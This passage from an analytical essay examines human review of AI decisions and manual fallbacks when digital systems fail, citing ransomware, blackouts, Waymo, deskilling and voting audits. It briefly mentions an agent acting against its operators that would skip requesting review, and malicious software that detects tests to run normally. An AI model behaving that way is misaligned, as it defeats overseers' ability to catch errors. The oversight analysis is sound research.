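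Even without counting the reviewer's pay, the review does more good than harm only if an error is over 33 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. The £180,000 transfer in the earlier example easily meets this condition, since holding it for a day cost about £25. An operation might not, because wrongly delaying it could also do serious harm.

Now suppose that the software sends only its 500 least certain decisions to the reviewer, and that these include eight of the ten errors:

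| | Review everything | Review the uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 10,000 | 500 |
| Errors among them | 10 | 8 |
| Errors stopped | 6 | 4.8 |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 5.2 |
| Sound decisions rejected | 200 | 10 |

One rejection in three is now justified. If the reviewer also checked the other 9,500 decisions, they would stop 1.2 more errors but reject 190 more sound decisions, or about 158 for each extra error stopped. Leaving those decisions out also gives the reviewer 20 times as long for each case. If the extra time raised the catch rate from 60% to 75%, the reviewer would stop six errors, as many as when reviewing all 10,000 decisions at the 60% rate.

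The improvement depends on the software being uncertain when it is wrong. If its uncertainty were unrelated to its errors, the 500 reviewed cases would contain an average of 0.5 errors, and the reviewer would stop an average of 0.3. A fouled sensor can cause the software to give a wrong answer with complete confidence, and an agent acting against its operators' wishes would have no reason to ask for a review. As with Utah's prescription renewals, checking a small random sample of the confident decisions would reveal a common mistake, but probably not two errors among 9,500 decisions.

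The reviewer's own error rates may also change with the mix of cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that when AI sorts mammograms, radiologists read a list with a higher share of cancers than usual, which may subconsciously alter how readily they flag a scan. An organisation therefore can't assume a reviewer's error rates on one mix of cases will hold for another.

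### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's can't simply adopt it. In an experiment with 199 people, described by Liu and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before relying on an AI. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less.

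The drawback of having reviewers decide first is that they have to repeat the system's work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and then had the extra task of checking the computer. Deciding first makes sense for a mammogram, which a radiologist can read in about a minute. But a reviewer would have to write the whole program to do the same for a coding agent that has worked for a day.

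For longer work, the reviewer could write down the requirements for a correct result beforehand. The evidence for organising a review around requirements is mixed. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's work, people found the most errors with the summary based on the task's requirements. But the final display, which built on that summary, didn't make people's judgements meaningfully more accurate. While the agent was working, people also changed their minds about what counted as correct, so requirements written in advance may need revising.

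### Planted errors

Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert an image of a weapon into a real bag's scan, then notify the screener that it was a test. Other organisations could test reviewers in the same way by planting errors among an AI's decisions, as long as approving a planted error has no effect. In Anthropic's study, approving the dangerous command did not cause anything dangerous to run.

The clearest benefit of planting errors is that it lets a manager measure what share a reviewer catches. With only ten real errors a month, that might take years, and the manager would hear only about the errors that came to light. If the manager plants 100 errors and the reviewer catches 60, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones, in which case the test would overstate how many the reviewer catches.

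The evidence that planting errors keeps people alert is less clear. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before the next three, and the share of silent errors participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. But every participant saw the results, so practice might explain the improvement.

Any alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, but if the pattern holds, planting an error once a week would do little to keep reviewers alert for the rest of the week.

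Bainbridge opposed artificially increasing the rate of computer failures because she thought operators would stop trusting the system. Telling a reviewer straight away that an error was planted should limit the loss of trust, because the reviewer then has no reason to blame the software for it. But planting 100 errors among 10,000 decisions would raise the error rate from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and a reviewer who got used to the higher rate might wrongly reject more decisions.

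### Fewer cases for each reviewer

Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). In Anthropic's figures, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests, which suggests how much workload matters. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so differences between testers may account for part of the drop.

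Reviewers also seem to catch more errors when they spend more time on each case. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing an error takes time, so the gap overstates the benefit of looking longer. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

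Limiting each reviewer's caseload requires more reviewers if the number of decisions stays the same. Reviewing 10,000 decisions at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours, while reviewing only the 500 uncertain ones takes 50. It therefore makes sense to send people fewer decisions as well as to hire more reviewers. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. They may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste, but they evidently read them. Even the testers who were fresh missed five out of six dangerous commands, so a lighter caseload isn't enough on its own.

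### Authority to refuse

Reviewers who notice an error must also be able to act on it. Perez had two language models classify incidents of AI harm, including those that could have been stopped but weren't. Where the harm was economic, informational or societal, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to halt the system. For physical harms and for AI agents, it was mostly the technical means. Giving reviewers authority would therefore help more in a welfare office than in a factory whose machine has no stop control.

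Employees may not use their formal authority if they expect trouble for doing so. Liu and colleagues cite Edmondson's study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, which found that teams whose members felt safe speaking up also did more to learn from their work. They conclude that workers need explicit protection when they slow a process to raise a safety concern. The reviewer in the worked example would need such protection because 33 of every 34 objections are mistaken. A manager could reasonably judge the reviewer by how many planted errors they catch, rather than by how often their objections are correct.

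Authority doesn't improve anyone's judgement, though, and Green argues that the power to override an algorithm isn't enough to make oversight work. A reviewer who is worse than the machine will do more damage with a real veto than with a nominal one, as the hotel reviews showed. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. The operators had the power to refuse, but they may have used it to keep their skills and make a dull job bearable, which are understandable reasons that have little to do with whether the computer was wrong.

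### Reviewing the system instead of each decision

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it in the decision and show evidence that any proposed human oversight will work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

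A benefits office that wanted caseworkers to approve an algorithm's decisions would first have to test the caseworkers on realistic cases, some with planted errors. If they caught 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the office couldn't offer their approval as a serious safeguard. It would have to improve the review, find another protection, or drop the algorithm.

Institutional review can also find errors that no individual reviewer could see. Suppose the algorithm refuses claims from one district twice as often as similar claims from elsewhere. Each refusal may look reasonable by itself, so a caseworker with 40 files might never notice the pattern, but an analyst comparing thousands of decisions could find it.

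The evidence that individual review is weak is much better than the evidence that Green's alternative, which remains a proposal, would work well. An agency could commission a test that favors its system, and members of the public may lack the time or knowledge to challenge the results. Approving a system in advance also doesn't prevent individual wrong decisions, so an irreversible action may still need a person or an automatic check when it happens. Vendors may update a model several times a year, and each update can change the errors it makes. The agency would have to repeat its tests every time, and a democratic process could hardly keep up.

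## Whether manual operation works when digital systems fail

When an automated system fails, people have to keep the service going without it. Engineers in Ukraine restored electricity by hand within six hours of a cyberattack. After a different cyberattack, Irish hospitals worked partly on paper for months and had to stop some treatments.

The table below lists failures of digital systems other than AI. Losing every computer is usually worse than losing one AI system, so these failures are a harsh test of manual operation. The test was easy in one respect, though, because these organisations still employed the people who normally did the work.

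| Case | What failed | What people did by hand | How long it lasted | What harm remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Remote control of more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers | Drove out and switched the power back on | Up to 6 hours without power, over 2 months of manual switching | Wrecked control equipment, little damage to the grid |
| Norsk Hydro, March 2019 | Computers and networks in 40 countries | Worked from paper orders and ran machines by hand | 6 to 8 weeks | About 800 million kroner in losses |
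| Irish health service, May 2021 | Patient records, laboratory systems, email | Wrote notes on paper, used mobiles and fax | About 4 months | Cancelled treatment, lost data, over €51 million in costs |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Almost all mains electricity | Restarted the grid in stages, directed traffic | About 16 hours in Spain | At least seven deaths |
| American water utilities, from July 2026 | Monitoring of pumps and valves, and sometimes control | Ran plants manually | 90 minutes in Braham, longer elsewhere | Flooding, low pressure, boil-water notices |

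### Ukraine's old switches

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers who had been inside the networks of three Ukrainian power distributors for months began opening circuit breakers by remote control. Operators at one company watched the cursor move across the screen by itself. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how the attackers also sabotaged efforts to restore power. They overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so nobody could close the breakers from the control room. They wiped hard drives, timed the backup power for phones and data centres to switch off, and flooded a call centre with calls.

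After the cyberattack on the Ukrainian power grid, engineers could still close breakers by hand at the substations. *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* (Behr and Sobczak, 2016) reports that crews restored power using the Soviet-era manual controls still in place there. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (SANS and E-ISAC, 2016) notes that automation had made the distributors interesting targets because it allowed someone to open breakers at many substations remotely.

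The outage was also fairly easy to fix by hand. SANS and E-ISAC rate its effect on the national power system as low, and the lines and transformers were intact, so restoring power mostly meant closing switches. Manual skill helps much less when the equipment itself is destroyed. Humphreys (2024), in *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid*, reports that the average Ukrainian household had gone without electricity for a total of five weeks by the end of 2022, after Russia began bombing the grid heavily that October. Humphreys also reports that some observers credit skilled manual override for Ukraine's resilience to cyberattacks. Stocks of spare equipment mattered more against physical attacks.

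### Norsk Hydro's paper orders

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, shut down its network on 19 March 2019 to contain ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. The company refused to pay. Nobody could use a printer, so managers wrote the first warning notices by hand.

Most factory machines could still run because they didn't depend directly on the company's main computer network. But the customer lists and order books were on locked computers, so workers often didn't know what to make. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* recounts that staff searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer details. A factory in Lichtervelde, Belgium, carried on almost as normal because its sales manager, who distrusted the IT system, printed all the orders every Monday and kept them in a ring binder.

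Hydro had automated some machines so thoroughly that nobody in its workforce had experience running them by hand. Retired employees came back to help, and Briggs (2019) reports in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* that they also knew the old paper system. Halvor Molland, a Hydro executive, thinks the headlines about pensioners saving the company went too far, but he says that its factories had removed "a few too many buttons" and that restoring some manual controls makes sense.

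Hydro said four of its five business areas kept production close to normal, though with a lot of extra labour. Output fell by half in the fifth, which shapes aluminium into components for carmakers and builders (Claims Journal, 2019). A week after the attack, it had recovered to between 70% and 80% (Hydro, 2019). Hydro estimated that the first full week cost 300 to 350 million kroner, around 40% of the eventual total. If that early estimate is right, much of the damage came before people had worked out how to manage without computers, and better preparation could have prevented some of it.

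### Four months of recovery in Ireland

When ransomware struck Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) on 14 May 2021, the HSE switched off all its systems, infected or not. Staff at about 4,000 sites lost access to patient records and laboratory systems. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE commissioned, says many health workers went back to pen and paper. Email and networked phone lines were also down, so staff used mobiles, old analogue phones and fax machines, or went to find each other in person.

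Hospitals kept much of the service open by using paper, but with gaps. They could still take X-rays, for example, but doctors couldn't compare them with a patient's earlier ones. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) points out that a paper form doesn't prompt anyone who leaves a box empty, so staff may have failed to record some information. Radiotherapy had no paper version, so five centres stopped treatment and the HSE arranged urgent care in private hospitals. According to The Stack, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services.

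The HSE needed 130 days to restore 99% of its applications, and recovery could have taken longer if the attackers hadn't released a decryption key after six days. PwC thinks the HSE would probably have lost a significant amount of data without the key, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. The HSE also had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so technicians couldn't begin with the ones that patients needed most.

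The attack cost the HSE €51 million in 2021, but this excludes the staff time spent keeping paper records and typing them into the computers afterwards, which may have been the largest cost of manual operation. The HSE couldn't tell auditors how much time this work had taken.

Slow work also leaves a backlog. Suppose an office working by hand handles only half its usual cases for eight weeks. It ends up four weeks behind, and if it can then process cases 10% faster than new ones arrive, it needs another 40 weeks to catch up.

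### Deaths during ransomware attacks on hospitals

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) estimated how many patients die because a hospital loses its computers. The study linked a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because an attacked hospital turns ambulances away and so treats a different mix of patients. The researchers dealt with this as follows:

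1. They looked only at patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, since the attack couldn't have influenced who they were.
2. They compared these patients' death rate with that of patients who had left the same hospital in the previous five weeks.
3. Patients still in bed on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have left, so the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals that weren't under attack.
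4. They subtracted one difference from the other, after adjusting for age, chronic illness, intensive care and similar factors. The remainder is the estimated effect of the attack.

They did this with two sets of comparison hospitals. The table gives the rise in deaths in hospital, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

| Comparison hospitals | All attacks | Without the two largest attacks |
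|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals elsewhere in the state | 1.27 (0.41 to 2.13) | 1.15 (−0.03 to 2.33) |
| Hospitals that attackers hit later | 1.40 (0.52 to 2.28) | 1.26 (0.14 to 2.38) |

For every 1,000 patients who were in hospital when an attack began, about 13 or 14 more died there than would have without the attack, with a plausible range of 4 to 23. Leaving out the two largest attacks barely changes the estimates but makes them less certain, and one of the estimates could then be due to chance.

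The study's headline figure, a 34% to 38% rise in the death rate, is relative to the average for the whole sample, which was under 4%. Patients already in hospital when an attack began were sicker, and their death rate before adjustment was already two to three percentage points higher. Relative to their own expected death rate, the rise was probably closer to 20–25%.

In an earlier version of the study, McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. Some of the patients who died in hospital might therefore have died soon after going home if the attack hadn't happened, since paper records can delay discharges, as they did in Ireland. McGlave and colleagues also estimated in the earlier version that attacks had killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients over the six years, according to Paubox, but they have since revised the results behind that estimate.

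The extra deaths resulted from losing the computers and working without them. They aren't an argument against paper, since a ward with neither computers nor paper would presumably do worse. The deaths occurred with the usual number of clinicians at work. Patient numbers at attacked hospitals fell by 17% to 24% in the first week, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the patients who went elsewhere, with no clear rise in deaths among their own. If a fault in a shared AI model hit every hospital in a region, there would be no unaffected hospital nearby to take those patients.

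### Restarting a grid, refilling a tower

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began too quickly for anyone to intervene, but the restart depended heavily on people. The voltage rose, power stations disconnected to prevent damage, and the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in about half a minute.

Most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps and controls, so they can't start when the grid is down. Engineers began with hydroelectric plants that can start from batteries, and brought in power from France and Morocco. They then rebuilt the grid in separate sections, matching supply to demand in each before joining them. Portugal's transmission network was working again soon after midnight and Spain's by about 4 a.m.

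During the blackout, police directed traffic at junctions where the lights had failed, and rescuers helped some 35,000 passengers off stranded trains. Hospitals ran on generators. Many phone masts had only a few hours of battery power, so communication became harder as the day went on. Spanish press reports linked at least seven deaths to the blackout. Three were in a family that had apparently inhaled fumes from a home generator, a fallback that can be deadly when used badly.

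The engineers were following the grid operators' written plans for a restart, and European rules require power stations that provide restart services to test them at least every three years. But few of the engineers could have practised a restart on this scale.

Operators at American water utilities faced a smaller version of the same problem during the 2026 attacks. Braham's crew could draw on stored water, but a plant that relies on continuous pumping might have only minutes before it loses pressure. The boil-water notices elsewhere show that manual operation didn't protect everyone.

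### Waymo's queue for human confirmation

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo says its cars drove through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests came in at once that some cars waited in the road for an answer, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

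A hypothetical example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, cars send ten requests a minute, and nobody waits. In a power cut, the cars send 60 a minute, and the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are standing still, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are stuck that few are left to send new requests.

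There were enough remote workers as long as the self-driving cars needed help at different times. The power cut left many cars needing help at once, and the remote workers became the bottleneck. Human drivers, who didn't need anyone's permission to proceed, coped better, although they also had to edge through unlit junctions in the dark.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The change should shorten the queue, but it removes some human checks in unusual conditions, when they are most likely to be useful. Waymo could keep the checks by hiring enough workers for the worst hour of the year, but most of them would have nothing to do the rest of the time.

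An alternative is to choose a better default for when nobody answers. For example, a car could pull over to the kerb while it waits for permission, so that a fire engine could get past.

### Endoscopists after three months with AI

Staff can lose a skill while still doing the same job. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths on the screen, but they still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

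| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point drop in adenoma detection during examinations without AI means that doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result.

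However, the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, against 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed. The last row of the table adds to these doubts, because it shows that doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, although randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI increases detection. Either the doctors' own skill had fallen by more than the AI added, or something else had reduced detection throughout.

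Losing 21% of a well-practised skill in three months would be very fast. It seems at least as likely that the doctors had got used to the AI highlighting things on the screen and searched less actively without it. That would be just as bad for patients as a loss of skill, but easier to reverse. A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then testing them all without it.

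### What airline pilots forget

Aviation has better evidence because researchers can test pilots in simulators. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, kept to the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Pilots weren't randomly assigned to routes, but there is no obvious reason why weaker pilots would end up on long-haul ones.

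Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use, and found that some skills last longer than others. Most pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

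If this holds outside aviation, an operator at the river plant will probably remember how to turn a valve, but may forget which valve to turn first or fail to realise that a pressure reading is false. A drill in which a supervisor calls out each step would exercise the skills people retain best, so the crew should have to diagnose the fault as well.

### When the staff have gone

Manual operation has tended to work when the equipment still had manual controls, enough people knew how to use them and had rehearsed, and the outage was short. Each of these conditions is harder to meet once AI has replaced the staff.

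The number of people matters even for a simple task. Suppose a power company has to close breakers by hand at 50 substations, and each visit takes a crew an hour and a half including the drive. With 25 crews, the job takes three hours. If the company has cut back to five crews because software does the switching, it takes 15 hours, however skilled those crews are. By then, batteries at phone masts and in the substations may be flat.

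Designers also have little reason to pay for a control panel in a plant where nobody works. Hydro's factories lost buttons even while operators still worked in them. Hydro's pensioners, like the retired COBOL programmers, had learned their skills in ordinary jobs that an AI-run factory wouldn't offer.

A company also may not control how long an outage lasts. Hydro rebuilt its systems from its own backups and could decide what to restore first. A company that rents its AI has to wait for the provider or a government to restore access, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

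A second AI model may be a better fallback than an inexperienced crew, but it would have done little for the Irish hospitals because they lost the computers it would have run on.

### How often to practise, and what it costs

Hydro had rehearsed for a cyberattack, and its executives say this helped them mobilise quickly, although they hadn't imagined an attack so large. Many other exercises are also too easy. Humphreys found that American grid exercises often start with everything in working order, including communications, whereas the Ukrainian engineers had to start with damaged controls and unreliable phones.

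Some of the best evidence on frequency comes from resuscitation, which hospital staff have to perform rarely, suddenly and well. Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned health workers to practise chest compressions and rescue breaths at different intervals, then tested them after a year:

| Practice | Share who performed excellently |
|---|---|
| Every month | 58% |
| Every 3 months | 26% |
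| Every 6 months | 21% |
| Every 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice was far better than less frequent practice, and the difference between practising every three months and every six was small. Running a water plant by hand is a different skill and may fade faster or slower. Still, many organisations manage only an annual drill, which seems a weak guarantee that staff will keep the skill.

The earlier small-town example gives a rough estimate of the value of practice. Even with its digital backup, the town had a 0.00145 chance each year of losing its water supply. That loss would cost $20 million, so the expected loss was $29,000 a year. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the manual crew's chance of success is therefore worth $2,900 a year. A drill that occupies eight operators for three hours at $50 an hour each would cost $1,200.

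- Quarterly drills cost $4,800 a year. They pay for themselves if they raise the crew's chance of success by 17 points compared with no drills at all.
- Monthly drills cost $14,400. The additional $9,600 is worth paying if they raise the chance by a further 33 points.
- If attacks become as common as ordinary faults, the average yearly loss rises to $189,000, and monthly drills need to add only about five points.

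In the resuscitation trial, monthly practice beat quarterly practice by 32 points, so on these figures the town would roughly break even by drilling every month. A utility that expects attacks should clearly drill monthly.

Besides costing wages, a realistic drill can cause harm. A hospital can't responsibly switch off its records on a full ward as a drill, given how many patients may die when attackers do the same. It can practise in a simulated ward or when computers are already down for maintenance. Endoscopists could stay in practice by doing one session in five without AI, but the patients in that session would lose any help from the AI. Their doctors would have to weigh that loss against the risk to later patients if the AI failed and nobody could manage without it.

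## Cash, paper ballots and offline public services

Trained staff can't take cash if the shop has no till, and nobody can recount an election held without paper. Businesses and public offices have little reason to keep older methods that few people use, so some governments require them by law. Norway and Sweden protect cash, Colorado makes officials check election results against paper ballots, and Brussels makes public offices keep a counter, a telephone line and a postal service. Lawmakers were mostly concerned about outages, software faults and the exclusion of citizens, but AI may make outages more common. *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026), a report by Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, warns that new AI models find software flaws faster, which can leave banks less time to fix them before someone attacks.

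### How a card can work without a connection

When a customer pays by card, the shop's terminal normally sends a request through the acquirer, a company that handles card payments for the shop, to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks the account and approves or refuses the purchase. If the data connection fails, the bank never receives the request. Without the bank's approval, an ordinary terminal refuses the sale, even if the customer has plenty of money.

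Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, agreed a way round this with banks, card networks and shops, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* describes how it works:

1. The customer inserts the card and enters the PIN. Tapping a card or phone doesn't work.
2. The chip in the card approves the purchase, up to a limit stored on it, without contacting the bank.
3. The terminal stores the payment.
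4. When the connection returns, the terminal sends its stored payments to the acquirer, which pays the shop. The bank takes the money from the customer's account and pays the acquirer.

The card issuer guarantees offline payments, so it bears the risk that the customer can't pay. The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets this guarantee at 2,000 kronor (about €200) or more for each purchase. If a customer with 500 kronor in the bank buys groceries for 1,800, the chip approves the sale because it has no record of the balance. The bank covers the full amount, which leaves the customer overdrawn by 1,300 kronor, and it bears the loss if the customer never repays. The chip also limits total offline spending. The agreement sets that limit at a week's essential shopping or more, and it resets when the customer next pays online.

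Because of this risk, people who can't have an overdraft don't get a card that works offline. The largest such group is the under-18s. The agreement covers food, medicine and fuel, but fuel only at staffed petrol stations, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026). Anyone who normally pays by phone needs the physical card and its PIN. The Riksbank is studying whether Swish, Sweden's popular payment app, could work offline too.

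The agreement is designed for losses of data communication lasting up to seven days. Power cuts are harder to handle because terminals have limited battery life and a shop's other equipment may need emergency power.

### Cash in four crises

People can pay each other with banknotes without power or a network connection. *Keep calm and carry cash* (Faella and Zamora-Pérez, 2025), a study for the European Central Bank, examines demand for banknotes in four crises. It estimates what demand would have been without each crisis, using earlier years or unaffected regions for comparison.

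| Crisis | Demand for cash |
|---|---|
| Greek debt crisis, from December 2014 | About €11.2 billion more than expected after six months |
| Pandemic, 2020 | Notes in circulation rose by over €140 billion, against a usual €55 billion a year |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | 36% more than expected in five nearby euro countries in the first month |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Withdrawals fell on the Spanish mainland that day, then rose far above normal |

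The first three rows are weak evidence that cash works as a fallback for payments. They show how much cash people withdrew, and most people were probably saving it. During the pandemic, people used less cash in shops. Greeks withdrew money while the computers were working, because they feared for their banks and their government's finances. The government then limited withdrawals from cash machines, so cash became hard to get when people most wanted it.

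During the blackout, card spending fell by about 41% in the affected parts of Spain, and online spending fell by about 54% nationally. For many people who had cash, it became the only way to pay. But total consumption fell by an estimated 34%, so cash replaced only part of the lost spending. Many cash machines had also lost power, which left people with only the notes they already held. In an earlier survey, 39% of Spaniards said they kept a cash reserve at home. Once the machines were working again, withdrawals on the mainland were about 41% higher than Faella and Zamora-Pérez would have expected, as people restocked and perhaps added to their reserves.

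Cash therefore protects people mainly if they withdraw it before the crisis. Authorities in the Netherlands, Austria and Finland suggest keeping roughly €70 to €100 per person, or enough for about 72 hours. The Riksbank recommends around 1,000 kronor per adult, according to its deputy governor (*Aino Bunge*, 2026). At 2% interest, keeping that at home costs 20 kronor a year, although a household with no savings may struggle to set it aside.

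### What a shop needs to take cash

Only about 3% of payments in Norwegian shops are in cash. For a shop with 1,000 customers a day, that is 30 cash payments. Suppose the till starts the day with 2,000 kroner in change, and each cash customer pays for 140 kroner of food with a 200-krone note. The change is enough for 33 customers, which covers an ordinary day. If the card system fails in the morning and everyone turns to cash, the change soon runs out. The shop can then serve only customers who have the exact amount, or round its prices.

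Norges Bank advises shops to keep change for both their normal tills and a backup, and to make sure both can record cash sales. It also recommends emergency power and a plan that staff rehearse regularly. Self-service checkouts make this harder, since a shop that replaces its cashiers with machines may have nobody to take cash.

Shops also need somewhere to get change and deposit their takings, and customers need somewhere to withdraw notes. Norwegian banks have closed many of their counters and cash machines and now rely heavily on about 1,450 grocery shops, where customers can withdraw cash at the till with a card from BankAxept, the national card network. If a fault takes the terminals offline, BankAxept's backup system lets customers keep buying food by card but not withdraw cash, so the same fault cuts off a large part of the country's cash supply. This is a common-cause failure, and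 Norges Bank calls it a weakness.

### Three laws on cash

Norway has the strongest rule of the three countries here. Since 2024, businesses that regularly sell to consumers on their own premises have had to let them pay in cash, up to 20,000 kroner. The government is considering lower limits as part of new rules against money laundering. Norges Bank would accept a limit of 10,000 or 15,000 kroner on the right to pay in cash, since that would still cover most everyday purchases, but it opposes a limit as low as 5,000.

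Sweden's law is narrower. Since 1 July 2026, food shops and pharmacies with staffed tills have had to accept cash, but only up to 5,920 kronor and 25 coins per purchase. A shop may refuse if taking cash would endanger its staff or if the cost might force it to close. *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt*, a report by the parliament's finance committee (Finansutskottet), considered supervision of the shops unnecessary because nearly all of them already accept cash. But the Council on Legislation, which reviews Swedish bills, called this part of the law ineffective because it has no sanctions and gives customers no right to insist on paying in cash, according to Alm Ericson's *med anledning av prop. 2025/26:199 Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt*, a Green Party motion. The council's objection seems right, because a duty to accept cash matters most once shops start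 to refuse it, and nobody could then stop them.

On 8 March 2026, more than 73% of Swiss voters backed a constitutional guarantee of cash, while 45.6% backed a rival proposal from a campaign group (Bloomberg, *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise*, 2026). The new clause requires the Swiss National Bank to guarantee the supply of cash, but it doesn't require shops to accept it. The government told voters in its booklet that the change would bring no new tasks or costs, according to *Cash In The Constitution* (von Wyl, 2026).

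### Who pays for cash?

Counting, transporting and guarding cash costs about the same whether few or many customers use it. Suppose it costs the Norwegian shop 300 kroner a day. With 30 cash payments a day, that is 10 kroner per payment. If the number of cash payments halves, the cost per payment doubles to 20 kroner.

The shop could treat taking cash as insurance against card failures. If it earns 30 kroner on each sale, a day without cards costs it 30,000 kroner, and taking cash might save half of that. Cash would pay for itself only if cards failed on more than seven days a year, unless cash customers would otherwise shop elsewhere. All these figures except the number of cash payments are invented. The shop's calculation leaves out most of the benefit, which goes to customers who can still buy food. Faella and Zamora-Pérez call cash a "spare tire" for the payment system and say that people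 who hold it also benefit others. That is a good reason for a law requiring shops to take cash, since a shop acting in its own interest would probably stop too early.

Cash also helps criminals launder money. Norway's economic crime authority argued for withdrawing the 1,000-krone note, the country's largest. Norges Bank decided to stop supplying new ones but keep existing notes valid. It can issue more in a serious crisis, when people might need to move large sums over long distances.

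Offline cards weaken the case for cash, because they work during the most common kind of failure at little extra cost to shops. But they don't help children, people without a suitable card, or anyone in a long power cut. Norges Bank doesn't think Norway's digital backups are good enough yet to reduce the role of cash in an emergency.

### Software independence

*On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) calls a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed bug or alteration in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the result. Even someone who secretly replaced all the software used in an election could not change the winner of such a system's vote without leaving evidence.

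A touchscreen machine without paper fails the test, because the only record of each vote is the one the software made. A system where voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them passes, because if the scanner miscounts, people can find the error by counting the same ballots. Some cryptographic systems offer another way to pass, by letting voters check that their votes reached the final count.

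*On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) describes a stronger version of software independence, in which officials can also correct a detected error without rerunning the election. Paper ballots usually allow this because a hand count can produce the right result.

Rivest considers it practically impossible to prove that such complex voting software is correct, and malicious code might pass even thorough testing beforehand by detecting the test and running normally. His maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". The same approach would work if an AI model read the ballots, because officials could compare its count with the paper without understanding the model.

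### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

Software independence only makes an error possible to find, so somebody still has to look. Counting every ballot by hand would work, but it is slow and usually unnecessary. Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain how a "risk-limiting audit" can check the winner from a small random sample. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count when the reported winner actually lost. In a ballot-comparison audit, officials proceed like this:

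1. They confirm that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots, and list how many each box holds.
2. They obtain the voting system's reading of every ballot and check that the readings add up to the reported totals.
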